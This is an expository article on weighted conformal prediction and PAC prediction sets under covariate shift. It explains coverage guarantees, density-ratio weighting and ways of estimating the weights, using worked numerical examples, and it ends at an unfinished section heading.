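# Weighted conformal prediction and PAC prediction sets under estimated covariate shift

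## What does a prediction set promise, and why does a change in the inputs break the promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer at a stated rate. For example, it might return "fox or dog" instead of a classifier's single label "fox", or an interval instead of a regression model's single number. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the framework in the 1990s. It assumes almost nothing about the model, which can be a neural network that nobody knows how to analyse, but the data used for calibration must resemble the data on which the model later runs.

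That resemblance commonly fails when the inputs come from a new population for which nobody has labelled examples. Two extensions address this case. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gave a method with a stricter kind of guarantee. Both start from the ordinary procedure for data without a shift.

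### Split conformal prediction

Take a trained model and m labelled examples that played no part in its training. These examples are the calibration set. A nonconformity score s(x, y) is a number that measures how badly the label y fits the input x according to the model. For a regression model f a common choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, and for a classifier it can be minus the estimated probability of y. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the split conformal procedure, which for a permitted miss rate α runs as follows:

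1. Compute the score of each calibration example, using its true label.
2. Sort the m scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up.
3. For a new input x, output every label y whose score s(x, y) is no higher than the threshold.

With m = 999 and α = 0.1, k is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is −0.12 in a classification task, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.12. When k is larger than m, which for α = 0.1 happens with fewer than nine calibration examples, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible label.

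Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. It is at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new example (with its true label, which the analyst cannot see) are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. Because the score function does not depend on the calibration set, the m + 1 scores are exchangeable too, so the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to m + 1. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all m + 1 scores. This happens with probability k/(m + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. The argument assumes that no two scores tie, but ties can only raise coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues also show that coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(m +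 1) when there are no ties.

So the guarantee is exact at any sample size and for any model, including a bad one. A bad model gives true labels high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, possibly until they contain every label. A procedure that always outputs every label has perfect coverage but is useless, so researchers judge methods by the size of their sets once coverage is secure.

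### An average over analysts, or a guarantee for most of them

The probability in the rank argument is taken over the calibration sample and the new example together. If a thousand analysts share one model and α = 0.1, and each has their own calibration sample of 999 examples from the same population, each will compute a threshold with its own true miss rate on future data. The marginal guarantee bounds the average of these miss rates at 10%, but not the miss rate of any one analyst. With continuous scores and large samples, about half of the analysts will miss more than 10% of the time, as Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*.

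Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across analysts. Without ties and when (1 − α)(m + 1) is a whole number, it is a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(m + 1) and α(m + 1), which has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(m + 2). With a 90% target and 999 calibration examples, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, and the unluckiest 5% of analysts have coverage below roughly 88.4%. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is three percentage points, which is a lot if the 90% was a safety requirement.

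A PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct", puts a limit on the share of unlucky analysts. It requires that

P(miss rate of the analyst's sets ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability runs over calibration samples only. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration samples must lead to sets that miss at most 10% of the time. Statisticians have known the same requirement since the 1940s from the theory of tolerance regions, as Park and colleagues note. Another name for it is a training-conditional guarantee.

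Split conformal prediction can meet this requirement if the analyst sets the target level slightly above 1 − α. Vovk proved in 2012 that the chance of a miss rate above α + γ is at most exp(−2mγ²), so it is enough to run the procedure at level 1 − α + γ, with γ = √(log(1/δ)/2m). Raising the target level this way is called inflation. For m = 999 and δ = 0.05, the increase is 3.9 percentage points. The exact Beta distribution allows a smaller correction of about 1.5 points, which means using roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th. Inflation makes the sets somewhat larger, and the guarantee requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the calibration examples have to be independent draws from one distribution, since otherwise the distribution of their scores need not approach the population's.

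### Covariate shift

The source distribution P is the population behind the calibration set, and the target distribution Q is the population on which the model now runs. Covariate shift means that P and Q differ in how often each input x occurs, but the distribution of the label given the input is the same in both. A standard example is demographic change, where some groups become more common but the relation between a person's characteristics and the outcome stays the same. Park and colleagues mention a driving system that is trained on daytime and night-time images and then operates at night. The unchanged relation between input and label is an assumption that unlabelled inputs alone cannot confirm.

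The analyst has labelled examples from P but only unlabelled inputs from Q, a setting that machine-learning researchers call unsupervised domain adaptation. The analyst cannot recalibrate on the target population, Q, because computing a calibration score requires a true label.

The unlabelled inputs can show how the two input populations differ. The density ratio, or weight, w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how many times as likely an input is under the target as under the source. It exists only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any set of inputs with probability zero under the source also has probability zero under the target. This condition holds when a system calibrated on both day and night images is moved to night driving. It fails if all the calibration images were taken by day, and then no weighting of them can provide information about night driving. Where the ratio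 exists, the source average of w(x)h(x, y) equals the target average of h(x, y) for any function h with a finite average. Weighted conformal prediction can therefore use weighted source data in place of the missing labelled target data to adjust the threshold.

An example with two groups of inputs, such as daytime images (group A) and night-time images (group B), shows what goes wrong without weights.

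| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source P | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the target Q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight w | 5/9 | 5 |
| Miss rate at the source threshold | 5% | 55% |

Suppose the calibration set is so large that sampling error in the threshold is negligible. The model is worse on group B, so the scores of the true labels are higher there, and the shared threshold excludes far more of them. On the source, the miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, as intended. On the target, it is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%. Coverage falls from 90% to 70% only because the mix of images has changed; the prediction set for any given image is as good as before.

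More calibration data from the source would not help, because the threshold would converge to the 90% point of the source scores and target coverage would converge to 70%. The PAC guarantee breaks in the same way. With large samples, nearly all of the thousand analysts would have target miss rates close to 30%, whatever δ they had chosen. Inflation protects against an unlucky draw from P, but here all of the draws come from the wrong population.

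A shift does not always lower coverage. If the miss rate had been 10% in both groups, the change of mix would not have affected coverage. If the sets had missed 11.1% of group A and nothing in group B, source coverage would again be 90% and target coverage would rise to 94.4%, but the sets would be larger than necessary.

Tibshirani and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest at a nominal level of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2%. They then resampled the test points so that some values of two of the five input variables became more common, and coverage fell to 82.2%. Because the shift was artificial and its form known, the drop can be attributed to the change in the inputs. In simulations for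 *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), changing the standard deviation of normally distributed inputs by only 20% moved the coverage of unadjusted methods substantially away from the nominal level in some settings.

Prediction sets that cover the true label 90% of the time at each input would also do so under any mix of inputs. With two known groups, an analyst can achieve this coverage for each group by computing a separate threshold in each. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for continuous inputs and real-valued labels, any procedure that guarantees coverage at each input for every possible data distribution must output sets of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. Useful sets that keep their coverage under a shift therefore require some knowledge of that shift.

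### How much an uncorrected set can lose

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. In the two-group example, that event is "the input belongs to group B", which has probability 0.5 under the target and 0.1 under the source, so the distance is 0.4. The distance also equals half the source average of |w(x) − 1|. Under covariate shift, the distance is the same for inputs alone as for inputs with their labels, because labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations.

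The probability of any event under Q differs from its probability under P by at most the total variation distance between them. Once the calibration sample is fixed, so is the threshold, and this limit applies to the event that the set contains the true label. The limit still holds after averaging over calibration samples, so an unweighted set has target coverage of at least 1 − α minus the distance. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the bound in essentially this way, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same step to models whose deployment changes the population. In the example, the bound guarantees coverage of at least 50%, and the actual coverage is 70%.

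*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result that lets every data point follow its own distribution, as when a population drifts over time. For independent data, its limit on the loss of coverage includes a factor of two, because the proof swaps the new example with a calibration example and so changes the data sequence in two places. For the two groups, this limit is almost 0.8. The direct argument is better when there is a single source and a single target.

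The direct bound is still often loose. In the example, the true loss of coverage is the change in group B's share times the difference between the two groups' miss rates, or 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.2. The bound allows for a difference of 1, which would mean sets that always succeed in group A and always fail in group B. Such sets are possible, and would have 90% coverage on the source and 50% on the target. The bound therefore cannot be improved here from the inputs alone, but most models' failures do not match the shift so closely.

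A shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the scores, so *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the source and target scores. In the two-group case, that gap is 0.4 times the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distribution functions. If the groups' gap is largest at the threshold, which has 95% of A's scores and 45% of B's below it, the bound is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.2, which equals the actual loss.

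Barber and colleagues observe that when inputs have many dimensions, the total variation distance between the distributions of the raw data may be extreme while the distance between the distributions of the residuals, each a single number, stays modest, especially if the drift occurs in features the model ignores. If a new camera leaves a recognisable trace in nearly every image, the distance between the raw data distributions is close to 1 and the bound based on it guarantees nothing, even if the model's errors are the same as before. The sharper, score-based bound requires the distribution of the target scores, which depend on labels the analyst does not have. Correia and Louizos add that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without access to the densities.

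## How does reweighting the calibration scores restore coverage?

Under covariate shift, weighting labelled source data by the density ratio w gives the target average of any function h of an input and its label:

E_P[w(X) h(X, Y)] = E_Q[h(X, Y)].

When there are finitely many possible inputs, each input x has probability p(x) under the source, and multiplying by w(x) gives q(x), its probability under the target. The labels at x follow the same distribution in both populations, so nothing else needs adjusting.

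If h is 1 when the score s(X, Y) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise, the right-hand side becomes the target miss rate at t, and the left-hand side becomes a weighted average over the source. In the example with daytime and night-time images, the weights were 5/9 and 5, so the left-hand side at the source threshold is 0.9 × 5/9 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 55% = 30%. This is the true target miss rate, and the calculation used no target labels. Weighted conformal prediction uses such a weighted average to choose its threshold, with a correction for the calibration set's finite size.

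### The weighted threshold

Assume for now that the analyst knows w exactly. A threshold set at the weighted quantile of the calibration scores is slightly too low, even when there is no shift. This quantile is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α, where calibration example i has the share w(X_i)/(w(X_1) + … + w(X_m)). *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives the case of ten equally weighted calibration examples and a 90% target. The weighted quantile is then the ninth smallest score, which has coverage of only 9/11, or about 82%. Ordinary split conformal prediction would use the tenth smallest score, with coverage 10/11, because its formula for k includes the new example as an eleventh.

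The method of Tibshirani and colleagues also counts the new example, at its own weight. For a test input x, let T(x) = w(X_1) + … + w(X_m) + w(x) be the total weight. Calibration example i gets the share p_i(x) = w(X_i)/T(x), and the test input gets p_∞(x) = w(x)/T(x). The procedure is:

1. Compute the score and the weight of each calibration example.
2. For a new input x, compute w(x) and the shares.
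3. Go through the calibration scores from lowest to highest, adding up their shares. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches 1 − α. If the total never gets there, the threshold is infinite.
4. Output every label y whose score s(x, y) is no higher than the threshold.

The procedure leaves the test input's share out of the running total, which in effect places it at a score of infinity, since the true score of the new example is unknown. The prediction set would be the same if the analyst instead placed the share at the candidate label's own score s(x, y) and kept the label when that score was no higher than the resulting quantile. If the score is above that quantile, moving the share up to infinity leaves the quantile unchanged, and the label stays out. If the score is at or below the quantile, moving the share up cannot lower the quantile, and the label stays in.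 With equal weights, both versions produce the ordinary split conformal set.

Multiplying w by a constant has no effect, because the constant cancels from every share. An analyst who knows that the target density is proportional to p(x)exp(x) can therefore use exp(x) as the weight without computing the normalising constant. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) uses the same invariance. The constant must be the same for the calibration weights and the test weight, because rescaling the calibration weights alone changes p_∞(x) and therefore the threshold.

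The threshold also varies between test inputs, unlike in the ordinary procedure, where the new example always has a share of 1/(m + 1). A test input with a larger weight takes more of the total, so the threshold must be higher before the shares of the calibration scores at or below it add up to 1 − α. An upper bound on w(x) is therefore a safe substitute when the test input's own weight is unknown, since it can only raise the threshold.

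In an example from Tibshirani and colleagues, the weights are known for the calibration records but not for the test patients. Hospital A has labelled records that include a sensitive yes-or-no characteristic. Hospital B wants predictions for its own patients but shares only their other characteristics and the overall fraction of "yes" patients. Given the sensitive characteristic, everything else follows the same distribution at both hospitals. If 40% of A's patients and 60% of B's are "yes", the weights are 1.5 for "yes" and 2/3 for "no". Hospital A can weight its own records exactly. It doesn't know which weight applies to each of B's patients, but it can use the larger one, 1.5, for all of them. This keeps the coverage guarantee but makes some prediction sets a little larger than necessary.

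Another option is to leave out the test input's weight, which gives a single threshold for all inputs. Pournaderi notes that this threshold is never higher than the one from the full procedure. This option lacks the exact guarantee, as the case with ten examples showed, but the difference in miss rates shrinks faster than 1/√m if the weights have finite variance.

### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

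The rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction relied on the new example's score being equally likely to take any position among the m + 1 scores. Under covariate shift, the positions are not equally likely, but we can still compute their probabilities.

Write z for an input together with its label. The density of drawing z_1, …, z_m from the source and z_{m+1} from the target is

p(z_1) ⋯ p(z_m) q(z_{m+1}) = w(x_{m+1}) · p(z_1) ⋯ p(z_{m+1}).

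The weight depends only on the input because the label part of q/p cancels. On the right, the product of source densities is the same in every order, so reordering the examples changes the joint density only through the weight of whichever example comes last. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. They define it more generally, with a joint density that is the product of one weight function for each position and a function whose value doesn't depend on order. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which all the weight functions are constant.

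Suppose now that someone shows the analyst all m + 1 examples, including the true label of the new one, but in no particular order. How likely is it that z_i is the test example? There are m! orderings with z_i in last place, each with a density proportional to w(x_i). Dividing by the sum over all orderings gives

P(z_i is the test example | the unordered collection) = m! w(x_i) / (m! Σ_j w(x_j)) = w(x_i) / Σ_j w(x_j),

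where j runs over all m + 1 examples.

We can check the formula with two images, one from the source and one from the target. Suppose one is a daytime image and the other is a night-time image. The formula gives the night-time image a probability of 5/(5 + 5/9) = 0.9 of being the test image. Calculating the probability directly gives the same result. A daytime source image with a night-time target image has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the reverse has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the night-time image is the test image with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

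Given the collection, then, the test score is a random draw from the m + 1 scores, with probabilities equal to the shares. The (1 − α) quantile of this distribution depends only on the collection, and by definition the draw is at or below it with probability at least 1 − α. This is true for every collection, so it is also true on average. This distribution places the test share at the test example's own score, but as shown above, moving that share to infinity does not affect whether the true label enters the set. Coverage on the target is therefore at least 1 − α.

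The proof holds for any model and any number of calibration examples, and it does not require the weights to be bounded. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for arbitrary shifts with a known density ratio. Covariate shift avoids two problems that arise in more general settings. If the ratio also depends on the label, the test example's weight changes with each candidate label, and unlabelled inputs alone are not enough to determine the ratio. For general weighted exchangeable data, the sums over orderings do not simplify and are hard to compute.

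The weighted guarantee has a looser upper limit on coverage than the ordinary one. When no scores are tied, ordinary coverage is at most 1/(m + 1) above its target, because each example has a share of 1/(m + 1). With unequal weights, a single example can have a large share, and Tibshirani and colleagues found no useful upper limit without further conditions on the weights. Lei and Candès showed that coverage is at most 1 − α plus the expected value of the largest share. Coverage can therefore be well above the target when a few examples have most of the total weight, which makes the prediction sets larger.

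### A worked example and the rule for all-label sets

Suppose nine calibration examples have scores 1 to 9 and the permitted miss rate is α = 0.2. Examples with scores 1 to 6 have weight 0.5, and those with scores 7 to 9 have weight 2, so the model does worse on inputs that are more common in the target population.

Without weights, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the threshold is 8. With weights, the threshold is the first score at which the accumulated calibration weight reaches 80% of the total weight, which includes the test input's weight. The accumulated calibration weight is 3 at score 6, 5 at score 7, 7 at score 8 and 9 at score 9.

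| Weight of the test input | Total weight | 80% of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 8.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 9.6 | infinite |

The first two inputs get a higher threshold than the unweighted 8, because the scores up to 8 hold only 7 of the 9 units of calibration weight. The third input's prediction set includes every label, because all nine calibration examples hold only 75% of the total weight, so the running total cannot reach 80%.

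Test inputs can also have different finite thresholds. At α = 0.3, the test input of weight 0.5 requires an accumulated weight of 6.65, which gives a threshold of 8, while the input of weight 2 requires 7.7, which gives a threshold of 9.

In general, the calibration examples hold a share of 1 − p_∞(x), which is below 1 − α exactly when p_∞(x) > α. The set therefore contains every label when the test input's share of the total weight exceeds α, or equivalently when

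w(x) > α/(1 − α) × (w(X_1) + … + w(X_m)).

In the example the limit is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. An input of exactly this weight still gets the finite threshold 9.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) describes the method as a hypothesis test, which gives the same rule. The p-value of a candidate label is the test input's share plus the shares of all calibration examples that score at least as high as the candidate. The set includes the label if its p-value is above α. Every p-value is at least the test input's share, so if that share exceeds α, the set contains every label.

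This rule does not depend on the scores. An input can get an all-label set even if the model is nearly perfect on similar inputs, because the calibration set has too little weight relative to the input's own. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) makes the related point that large weights can push the threshold to infinity without altering the coverage statement, since a set that contains every label always contains the true one.

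For the night-time images with weight 5 and α = 0.1, the calibration weights must add up to at least 45. Source weights average one, so this takes about 45 calibration examples, compared with nine without shift.

The rule also implies that an input x can have an informative set only if the allowed miss rate is at least its own share of the total weight, p_∞(x). *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) works out this limit for predicting a person's response to a treatment from data on people who received it. People who were unlikely to get the treatment are rare in such data, and each person's weight is proportional to 1 divided by their probability of treatment. Suppose 99 treated people each had a probability of 1/2, giving each a weight of 2, and a new person had a probability of 1/50, giving a weight of 50. The new person's share is 50/248, or about 20%.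 A 90% target allows a miss rate of only 10%, so this person has no finite interval, however well the outcome model fits.

Randomisation can make the rule less strict. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies a weighted procedure that draws one uniform random number U between 0 and 1 for each test input. When there are no ties, such procedures usually multiply the test input's share in the p-value by U, which makes coverage exactly 1 − α. For the test input of weight 3, labels with scores above 9 then have a p-value of 0.25U. They enter the set only if U is above 0.8, so the set is finite four times out of five. The disadvantage is that two analysts with identical data can get different sets for the same input.

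### The aircraft-noise experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on the aircraft-noise recordings, where the artificial shift had reduced the coverage of unweighted intervals to 82.2% at a nominal 90%. In each of the 5,000 trials, they created the shift by drawing test points with replacement, with probability proportional to exp(x_5 − x_1), where x_1 is the logarithm of the sound's frequency and x_5 is the logarithm of a thickness measured on the wing's suction side. This exponential tilt made low frequencies and large thicknesses more common. The tilt equals the density ratio up to a constant, so the true weights were available.

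With the true weights, average coverage rose to 90.8%. With weights estimated using a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, it was 91.0%, whether the classifier was logistic regression or a random forest.

With weighting, coverage varied more from trial to trial than it had without a shift. A weighted quantile depends mostly on the calibration examples with large weights, so it fluctuates like a quantile from a smaller sample. To test this explanation, the researchers ran the unweighted method on unshifted test data, with the calibration set reduced to the "effective sample size" calculated from the weights. The spread of coverage was almost the same as with weighting. Estimating the weights increased the spread only slightly.

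The weighted intervals were longer than the unweighted intervals computed from this reduced calibration set. The researchers expected this because they had fitted the regression to the source population without adjusting it for the target. They also applied estimated weights to test data without any shift. Weights from logistic regression gave nearly the same coverage and lengths as the unweighted method, and weights from random forests made both slightly more variable.

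The results with true weights agree with the theorem. The 91.0% coverage with estimated weights is weaker evidence of how the method performs in practice, because the conditions were favourable. The data had only five input variables, covariate shift held by construction, and the logarithm of the true weight was a linear function of the inputs, as logistic regression assumes.

### What the theorem leaves open

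*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the weighted guarantee, like the ordinary marginal one, is an average over calibration samples and has no parameter for the failure rate. The extra variation in the aircraft-noise trials suggests that this limitation matters more under a shift. A guarantee for one calibration sample needs further work.

The restored coverage is also an average over target inputs. In the day-and-night example, a weighted threshold might lower the target miss rate to 10% by missing 1% of the daytime images and 19% of the night-time ones. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* also notes that density-ratio weighting restores average coverage but does not ensure a small error at particular inputs. The average can be even less informative when some prediction sets contain every label. If a fifth of the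 target inputs get such sets, their coverage is 100%, so overall coverage can be 90% even if coverage on the rest is only 87.5%. An analyst who reports coverage on a test set should therefore also report how many sets were uninformative.

The average applies to only one target population. If night-time images went from 50% to 80% of the target, sets that missed 1% of daytime images and 19% of night-time images would miss 15.4% overall. The analyst could keep the calibration scores but would need new weights.

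Finally, the proof assumes that the weights are known, at least up to a constant factor. They determine the probability that each example in the collection is the test example, so wrong weights make those probabilities wrong. Sometimes the weights are known from the study design, as when a survey fixes its sampling probabilities or a trial assigns treatment at random. In most other applications, the analyst has to estimate them from unlabelled inputs.

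## How are the weights estimated from unlabelled inputs?

When the inputs fall into a few known groups, estimating the density ratio is a matter of counting. Suppose that in the example with daytime images (group A) and night-time images (group B) the analyst knows the source shares, 90% and 10%, and finds 100 night-time images among 200 unlabelled target images. The estimated target share of group B is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035 and a 95% margin of about 0.07. Dividing by the source shares gives the weights:

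| Target share of group B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (lower end) | 0.63 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 0.50 (estimate) | 0.56 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.57 (upper end) | 0.48 | 5.7 | 11.9 |

The threshold depends only on the relative weight, which is 25% below the estimate at one end of the interval and 33% above it at the other. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many target images.

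If the source shares are also estimated from a sample, they can have a larger relative error than the target shares. With 100 night-time images among 1,000 source images, the margin of error on the 10% share is 1.9 percentage points, or 19% of the share itself, compared with 14% for the target share.

Most inputs don't come in ready-made groups. Nearly every photograph is unique, for example, so an estimator has to generalise from each input to similar ones. The three methods below do this differently, but in the two-group example they all reduce to the same count.

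### Classifier odds

The most common method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Pool N_P source inputs and N_Q target inputs, and pick one at random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x in this pool came from the target is

P(target | x) = N_Q q(x) / (N_Q q(x) + N_P p(x)).

Dividing by P(source | x), which has the same denominator, gives the odds, N_Q q(x) / (N_P p(x)). Therefore

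w(x) = (N_P/N_Q) × P(target | x) / P(source | x).

With 1,000 source and 200 target images, group B contains 100 of each, so its odds are 1 and its weight is 5. Group A contains 900 source and 100 target images, so its odds are 1/9 and its weight is 5/9. Tibshirani and colleagues left out the factor N_P/N_Q, which is 5 here, because it is a constant, but it matters when an analyst compares the weights with a fixed cap.

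This method is weak when probabilities are near 1, because small errors there can produce large errors in the odds. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.99 and the classifier outputs 0.9999. The error is below 0.01, but the odds rise from 99 to 9,999. In the aircraft-noise trials, random forests gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore restricted the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

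Very unequal sample sizes make such spikes more likely. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) addresses the spikes by training classifiers on many resamples with equal numbers from each population, which makes the factor N_P/N_Q equal to 1. It also combines the results and mildly clips the largest weights.

Another fix is to calibrate the classifier's probabilities, so that about 80% of the inputs given a probability of 0.8 come from the target. Park and colleagues sorted held-out source and target inputs into ten bins by the classifier's output. Each bin's weight was its share of the target inputs divided by its share of the source inputs. The classifier then only has to rank inputs well, because the weights are computed from the bin counts.

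When the target consisted of ImageNet photographs with synthetic distortions, the PAC method with raw odds returned all 1,000 labels for every image. Binning the weights reduced the sets to 15.9 labels on average, and they missed the true label 9.5% of the time, against a limit of 10%. On three of the shifts between image styles in the DomainNet dataset, however, binning alone left the average miss rate slightly above the limit, at up to 10.7%. The full method therefore also puts confidence intervals around the binned weights.

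### Least-squares importance fitting

A second approach fits the ratio directly, by choosing the function v that minimises the average squared error E_P[(v(X) − w(X))²]. This looks impossible, because w is unknown. But expanding the square gives

E_P[v(X)²] − 2 E_P[v(X)w(X)] + E_P[w(X)²].

The last term does not depend on v, and the middle expectation equals E_Q[v(X)], the plain target average of v. Halving what remains gives the objective

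R(v) = ½ E_P[v(X)²] − E_Q[v(X)],

which involves only averages that the analyst can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Its minimiser over all functions is w, because R(v) differs from half the squared error only by a constant. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, start from the sample version:

(1/2N_P) Σ v(X_i)² − (1/N_Q) Σ v(X̃_j),

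where the X_i are source inputs and the X̃_j are target inputs. For two groups with weights a and b, the objective is ½(0.9a² + 0.1b²) − 0.5a − 0.5b. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 5/9 and b = 5.

The fit typically fails by overfitting where the target has many inputs and the source sample has few. The squared term penalises large values of v only at source inputs, so in a region with target inputs but no source inputs, a sufficiently flexible v can grow without limit while the objective keeps falling. Wang and Goel prevent this by capping the candidate functions during the fit.

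### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching chooses one weight for each calibration input, so that the weighted calibration inputs resemble the target inputs as a group. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity between two inputs, such as a bell-shaped function of their distance. A kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, with k(x, x′) as the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). For suitable kernels, the average of φ determines the whole distribution. Since the source average of w(X)φ(X) equals the target average of φ(X), the true weights match the two averages exactly. The method looks for the ŵ_i that come closest on the samples:

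minimise ‖(1/m) Σ ŵ_i φ(X_i) − (1/N_Q) Σ φ(X̃_j)‖².

Each weight must lie between zero and a cap, and the mean weight must be close to 1. Expanding the square leaves only kernel values between pairs of inputs, so there is no need to compute φ. A standard quadratic programming solver finds the weights.

The cap rules out infinite weights, but a kernel that is too narrow can prevent any correction. If the kernel is so narrow that no calibration input resembles any target input, equal weights minimize the objective. The method also produces no weight for a new test input, so Laghuvarapu and colleagues compute a single threshold without the test input's share and lose the exact guarantee.

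### Why many input variables make estimation hard

An example from Wang and Goel shows how quickly source data become scarce in parts of the input space as the number of variables grows. Source inputs are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. The target draws 90% of its inputs in the same way and the other 10% from a smaller cube in one corner. If the smaller cube has sides of length 0.5, then with two variables it covers a quarter of the square, the weight there is 1.3, and about 250 of 1,000 source inputs fall inside. With ten variables, it has 1/1,024 of the volume and the weight is about 103. On average, only one of 1,000 source inputs then falls inside, and there is a 38% chance that none do, whereas about 100 of 1,000 target inputs would. No estimator can reliably recover a weight of 103 from so few source inputs.

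A flexible classifier can separate the two samples perfectly even when both come from the same population. Logistic regression can almost always do this when it has as many variables as there are pooled inputs. Without a penalty on large coefficients, its probabilities then go to 0 and 1, and the weights go to zero and infinity. A penalty keeps the weights finite, but their size depends heavily on the penalty's strength.

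Sometimes the populations themselves barely overlap, as when a new camera leaves a trace in every image. Many small differences can also produce a large shift. The chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the source, measures the strength of a shift. For independent variables, one plus the total divergence is the product of one plus each variable's divergence, so a hundred variables with a divergence of 0.05 each give a total of about 130. The true weights are then extreme, and even a perfect estimator would reproduce them.

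*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls density-ratio estimation ill-posed in high dimensions and avoids it. It can do so because its operator controls how far the new distribution moves from the old one and sets a bound on the ratio directly. An analyst who is given a new population cannot control how far it differs from the old one.

### Estimating the ratio on a representation

The usual fix is to replace x with a shorter summary T(x) and estimate the ratio between the target and source distributions of T(x). The summary can be the last hidden layer of a neural network, a few selected variables or a single number. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) analyses how this affects the guarantee. The true ratio for a summary value is the average of w(x) under the source distribution over all inputs with that value, so using the summary cannot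 increase the largest weight or the chi-squared divergence.

In one of Pournaderi's examples, the label depends only on a first variable and the shift affects only a second, independent one. If the second variable's mean moves by 2.5 standard deviations, the chi-squared divergence exceeds 500. Keeping only the first variable removes the shift, so unweighted conformal prediction is valid.

This repair also assumes that the distribution of the label given T(x) is the same in both populations, which covariate shift for the full input does not imply. Suppose a representation discards brightness, so that daytime and night-time images look alike. The estimated weights are then all close to 1, and coverage stays at the uncorrected 70%. Weighting by T(x) cannot fix this because, for a given value of T(x), the source scores are 90% daytime and 10% night-time, while the target scores are half and half.

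The assumption holds if T(x) keeps everything in the input that the density ratio depends on, or everything that the label depends on. In the example, a summary that records only "day" or "night" meets the first condition, even though it leaves out what the image shows. If neither condition is met, the two label distributions given T(x) can differ. Pournaderi calls this difference leakage and defines it as the total variation distance between the two distributions, averaged over the target. Guaranteed coverage falls by at most this amount.

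Adding variables to the summary does not always reduce leakage. Suppose the shift raises two independent variables equally and the label depends only on their difference. With neither variable in the summary, leakage is zero because the difference has the same distribution in both populations. With only the first variable, leakage is positive because the second tends to be higher after the shift at any given value of the first. With both, leakage is zero again. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly finds that either a classifier's last hidden layer or its sorted class scores can have the smaller bias, even though the sorted scores are a function of the hidden layer. The weights are easier to estimate from the scores because there is only one score per class.

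An analyst can also use T(x) for the weights alone and compute the nonconformity scores from the full input. The distribution of the score given T(x) then has to be the same in both populations. This is often easier to achieve, since a good model already accounts for much of how the label depends on the input. T(x) has to capture what makes the model's errors larger or smaller, which can be hard to learn. In a simulation with 40 variables and 2,000 training examples, Pournaderi estimated the relevant direction with an error of about 19 degrees, and coverage fell about one percentage point below the target.

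The finite-sample result also requires the analyst to choose T without looking at the calibration data, for example by using a network layer learned on separate training data.

### A comparison on molecules

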